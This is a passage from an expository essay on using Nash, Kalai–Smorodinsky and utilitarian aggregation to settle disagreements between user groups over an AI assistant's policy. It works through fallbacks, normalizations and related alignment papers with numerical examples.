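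A Nash solution can also arise without anyone calculating it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies models that train on selections from their own output. In each round, one of two reward functions picks a winner from many candidates, and the model learns to produce more like it. With only one reward function, the output collapses onto that function's favourites. With two, the paper proves that under certain conditions the model settles on a mixture of both functions' favourites. In an idealised case, this mixture is a weighted Nash solution, and each function's weight is the share of rounds in which it picks the winner. Each function's zero point is, in effect, a model that never produces its favourites. The paper illustrates the process with synthetic data, tracking the average reward and its variance.

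This process can eliminate a good compromise. Suppose the utilities in the running example serve as rewards and each group's function selects half the winners. Selection probabilities rise exponentially with reward, so A's function is about 20 times as likely to select a given R answer as a given Q answer, and B's is about 7 times as likely to select a P answer as a Q answer. Q answers disappear, and the model ends up giving about half P answers and half R answers. That gives A 4.5 and B 5, although Q would have given them 6 and 8. The mixture is a Nash solution only if the groups' utilities rise exponentially with these rewards, or if Q was never an option.

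### Other methods that use Nash's name

Some methods apply bargaining to training objectives instead of groups of people. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes an approach that Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each task would benefit from a different change to the model's parameters, and the Nash solution selects a compromise, with no change as the fallback. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a version for language models, in which each objective's weight is roughly the reciprocal of its gain, as in the Nash solution. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses Nash bargaining to assign credit during training. In *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), the fallback is the set of losses at a competitive equilibrium, which the algorithm computes first.

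An objective such as fluency has no welfare and can't be treated unfairly, so these methods avoid most of the questions about comparing people. If groups of people replaced the objectives, the fallback at each step would be the current model, so anything a group gained in one step would become part of its fallback in the next.

Other methods, including Nash learning from human feedback, are named after the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Nash learning, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes it, has two imaginary players who each try to produce the answer that people prefer. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they have nothing to bargain over, and neither represents a group of users. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) looks for an equilibrium between a model's policy and the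 weights on its objectives. The terms are easy to confuse, since *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) calls an equilibrium policy a "Nash solution". The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) separates the two ideas by classifying bargaining objectives as "non-game alignment".

### Choosing the fallback

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the fallback as something "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". In the running example, we assumed that neither group would have an assistant without an agreement. The table shows how the outcome depends on that assumption. Each pair gives A's utility and then B's, in the original units.

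| If the groups don't agree | Fallback | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an assistant | (0, 0) | (6, 8) | (6.35, 7.06) |
| A uses a model of its own | (4, 0) | (6.5, 6.67) | (7.03, 5.25) |
| Both keep a present model that favours B | (2, 6) | (6, 8) | (5.22, 8.26) |
| A coin toss decides whose favourite policy to adopt | (4.5, 5) | (6, 8) | (6.25, 7.33) |

In the second row, A will no longer accept less than 4. Under the Nash solution, the groups adopt R instead of Q with probability 1/6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves further because A's fallback of 4 also lowers the most B can get, from 10 to 8.67. Both groups rank P, Q and R as before.

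Having no shared assistant is a simple fallback but rarely credible, because a developer whose users disagree will probably release something anyway. Letting each group use its own model is more realistic when the groups can afford it. But if separate models gave A 7 and B 6, no shared policy would be better for both, so the groups would have no reason to bargain. Separate models also don't work if one group's use of its model affects the other. For example, a rule against helping with cyberattacks achieves little if each group can opt out of it.

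Using the present model as the fallback guarantees that no group loses from the change. It also preserves any advantage the developer has already given to one group, so it raises the same problem as other unjust fallbacks. In the third row, the present model favours B, and so does the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

An online introduction to comparing utilities, written for AI alignment researchers, shows how easy it is to choose the wrong fallback. Ann and Ben can each pick up a dollar, but if Ann leaves hers, Ben can take both. Ann can therefore get at most $1 and Ben at most $2. If the fallback is nothing for either of them, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann about $0.67 and Ben $1.33. Ann gives up a third of her dollar only because Ben could have taken it if she had left it.

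The introduction presents this as a reason to doubt the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the discussion below it, a reader replied that the mistake was in the fallback. Ann and Ben can each be sure of a dollar without the other's help, so the fallback is $1 each and they have nothing to bargain over. The reader added that this way of finding a fallback is less natural for an AI system with many users, because it isn't clear what the users could do on their own. A possible substitute is to pick a user at random and do what is best for that user, as in the last row of the table.

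That substitute doesn't depend on the present model or on anyone's wealth, but it rewards a group whose favourite policy does a lot of harm to others. If R gave B −20 instead of 0, the coin toss would give B an expected utility of −5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would then give B 4 instead of 7.33, and A 6.43 instead of 6.25. B would accept less to avoid R, even though R could have been left off the list of policies.

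### Best cases, parties and small stakes

The list of policies can change the outcome even when the fallback is fixed. Suppose A proposes an assistant that refuses to serve B, worth 12 to A and 0 to B. With a fallback of (0, 0), the Nash solution stays at Q. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the new policy a probability of about 23 percent, which raises A's utility from 6.35 to 7.38 and lowers B's from 7.06 to 6.15. A developer could rule out such policies before the bargaining starts, but would then also be setting A's best case, and with it the unit in which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution measures A's gains.

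Someone must also decide who the parties are. Zhong and colleagues take as given who the parties are, how they are weighted and which of their preferences are admissible. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the 75 groups come from 14 demographic categories, such as gender, age and education, so one person belongs to several groups. Dividing age into more bands would add groups, which could shift the outcome under a Nash product, just as splitting A into three did. People who don't use the assistant but are affected by it may belong to no group.

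Developers must also decide how to treat groups with little at stake. *Policy Aggregation* leaves out anyone who is indifferent between all policies and puts everyone else's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who barely cares which policy is chosen therefore counts in full, but is left out if that slight preference disappears. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions have the same discontinuity. A developer could exclude groups whose stakes are too small, but applying one threshold to different groups requires comparing their stakes, which scale invariance was supposed to make unnecessary.

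### Treating the bargain as a procedure

One response is to accept all these choices as the rules of a procedure and claim nothing about welfare. Nobody expects an election to show that the winners gain more than the losers lose. Similarly, groups could agree to use the Nash solution because it treats their choices alike and gives each group more than its fallback.

This avoids the dispute that Robbins started. It also fits with *Position* (2026), in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow normative standards negotiated by all the relevant stakeholders, instead of aggregated preferences. A negotiation may not even need numerical utilities. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), a mediator uses only the directions in which the parties want an outcome to move, and these directions carry no unit of utility.

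A developer who calculates the Nash solution from survey data hasn't held a negotiation. The surveyed groups never had a chance to refuse the result, so their consent can't justify it. The developer would have to give them a real veto or find another justification.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) found that a real veto has drawbacks in games where language models represented three groups. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. GPT-4.1 played 12 games under two messaging conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all of them harmed one group. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped everyone.

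Ali then ran 60 games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, under unanimity. Two of the four possible plans helped every group, and one representative always requested such a plan. Even so, the groups agreed on such a plan in only 6 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. This help required no interpersonal comparison, because counting the groups that gain only involves comparing each group with its own fallback. But the representatives were language models instructed to maximise their own group's payoff, and real representatives might behave differently.

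Real negotiations also reward qualities that have little to do with fairness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a model of alternating offers in which more patient parties have more bargaining power. A group that urgently needs the assistant would then get less because it is less able to wait.

### Stating the comparison openly

A developer could instead say how the groups' gains compare and defend that judgment in public. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that alignment researchers often use Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to justify combining preferences. By this theorem, if each group and the AI system all maximise expected utility, and the system prefers one option to another whenever every group does, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the groups' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to choose them.

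Neither scale-invariant solution fits this description. If only P and R are available, both solutions select an even lottery between them and rank it above either policy for certain. Nobody who maximises expected utility can prefer a coin toss to both of its results. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also concludes that neither solution is "consistent with rationality" when we treat its choices as a group's preferences. A defender can reply that a group isn't a person, and that giving both sides a fair chance is a good reason to toss a coin.

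An open comparison may not have to be precise. In the running example, a utilitarian chooses Q as long as one unit for A is worth between 1/3 and 8/3 of a unit for B, so the developer would only need evidence that the true figure lies in that eightfold range. An egalitarian needs a much better estimate, because the egalitarian solution gives A 8 units if the figure is 1/3 and 3.33 units if it is 8/3.

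People who disagree about such a comparison at least know what they disagree about. They can dispute whether an hour of saved work matters equally to everyone, or offer evidence that one group depends on the assistant. With the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they would first have to notice that the list of policies had set the exchange rate between people's utilities.

The main objection is that the developer would be judging whose gains matter more, despite having a commercial interest in the answer and no mandate from the groups. A measurable standard such as hours saved also leaves out whatever is hard to measure, and groups that know the standard can exaggerate their needs. Someone who thinks A and B have equal claims would reject the approach even if the measurements were perfect.

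*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises preference aggregation on practical, political and foundational grounds. If it is right, better measurements alone won't justify the result of aggregation.

### Acting where the normalizations agree

A more cautious developer could calculate the outcome under several scales and act only when the results agree. The table gives these outcomes for the original three policies and for the earlier example in which S, worth 0 to A and 9 to B, replaces R. The fallback is (0, 0) in both cases.

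| Method | With P, Q and R | With P, Q and S |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Q | Q |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Q with 15/17, R with 2/17 | P with 1/6, Q with 5/6 |
| Largest sum with equal ranges | Q | Q |
| Largest sum with equal variances | Q | P |

With the original policies, three methods choose Q and the fourth chooses it about 88 percent of the time, so a developer could adopt Q without deciding which scale is right. Mariotti defended the Nash solution for a similar reason, as he wanted a choice that would not prove unfair whatever the correct scales were. Publishing all the results would also let the groups see which results depend on a disputed normalization.

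If S replaces R, the methods no longer agree. The developer would have to decide whether a 1/6 chance of P is close enough to Q, and what to do about the method that selects P outright.

Agreement can also be misleading. All four methods ignore how much each group depends on the assistant, so they would still agree on Q if A relied on the assistant for essential help and B used it only for fun. Adding methods that use other information can break the agreement. For example, the plain sum of fitted rewards selects R. Whoever chooses the methods therefore has considerable influence over when the developer may act.

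If only P and R are available, adding up utilities scaled to equal ranges gives no answer because every lottery between them ties, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select the 50–50 lottery. The online introduction doesn't settle which method to use. It leans towards normalization because bargaining solutions reward threats, but concedes that bargaining does better when two people have to split a dollar.

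The developer has to run some model while the methods disagree. Keeping the present one, which is the obvious choice, makes it the fallback and gives the group it favours a reason to prolong the disagreement.
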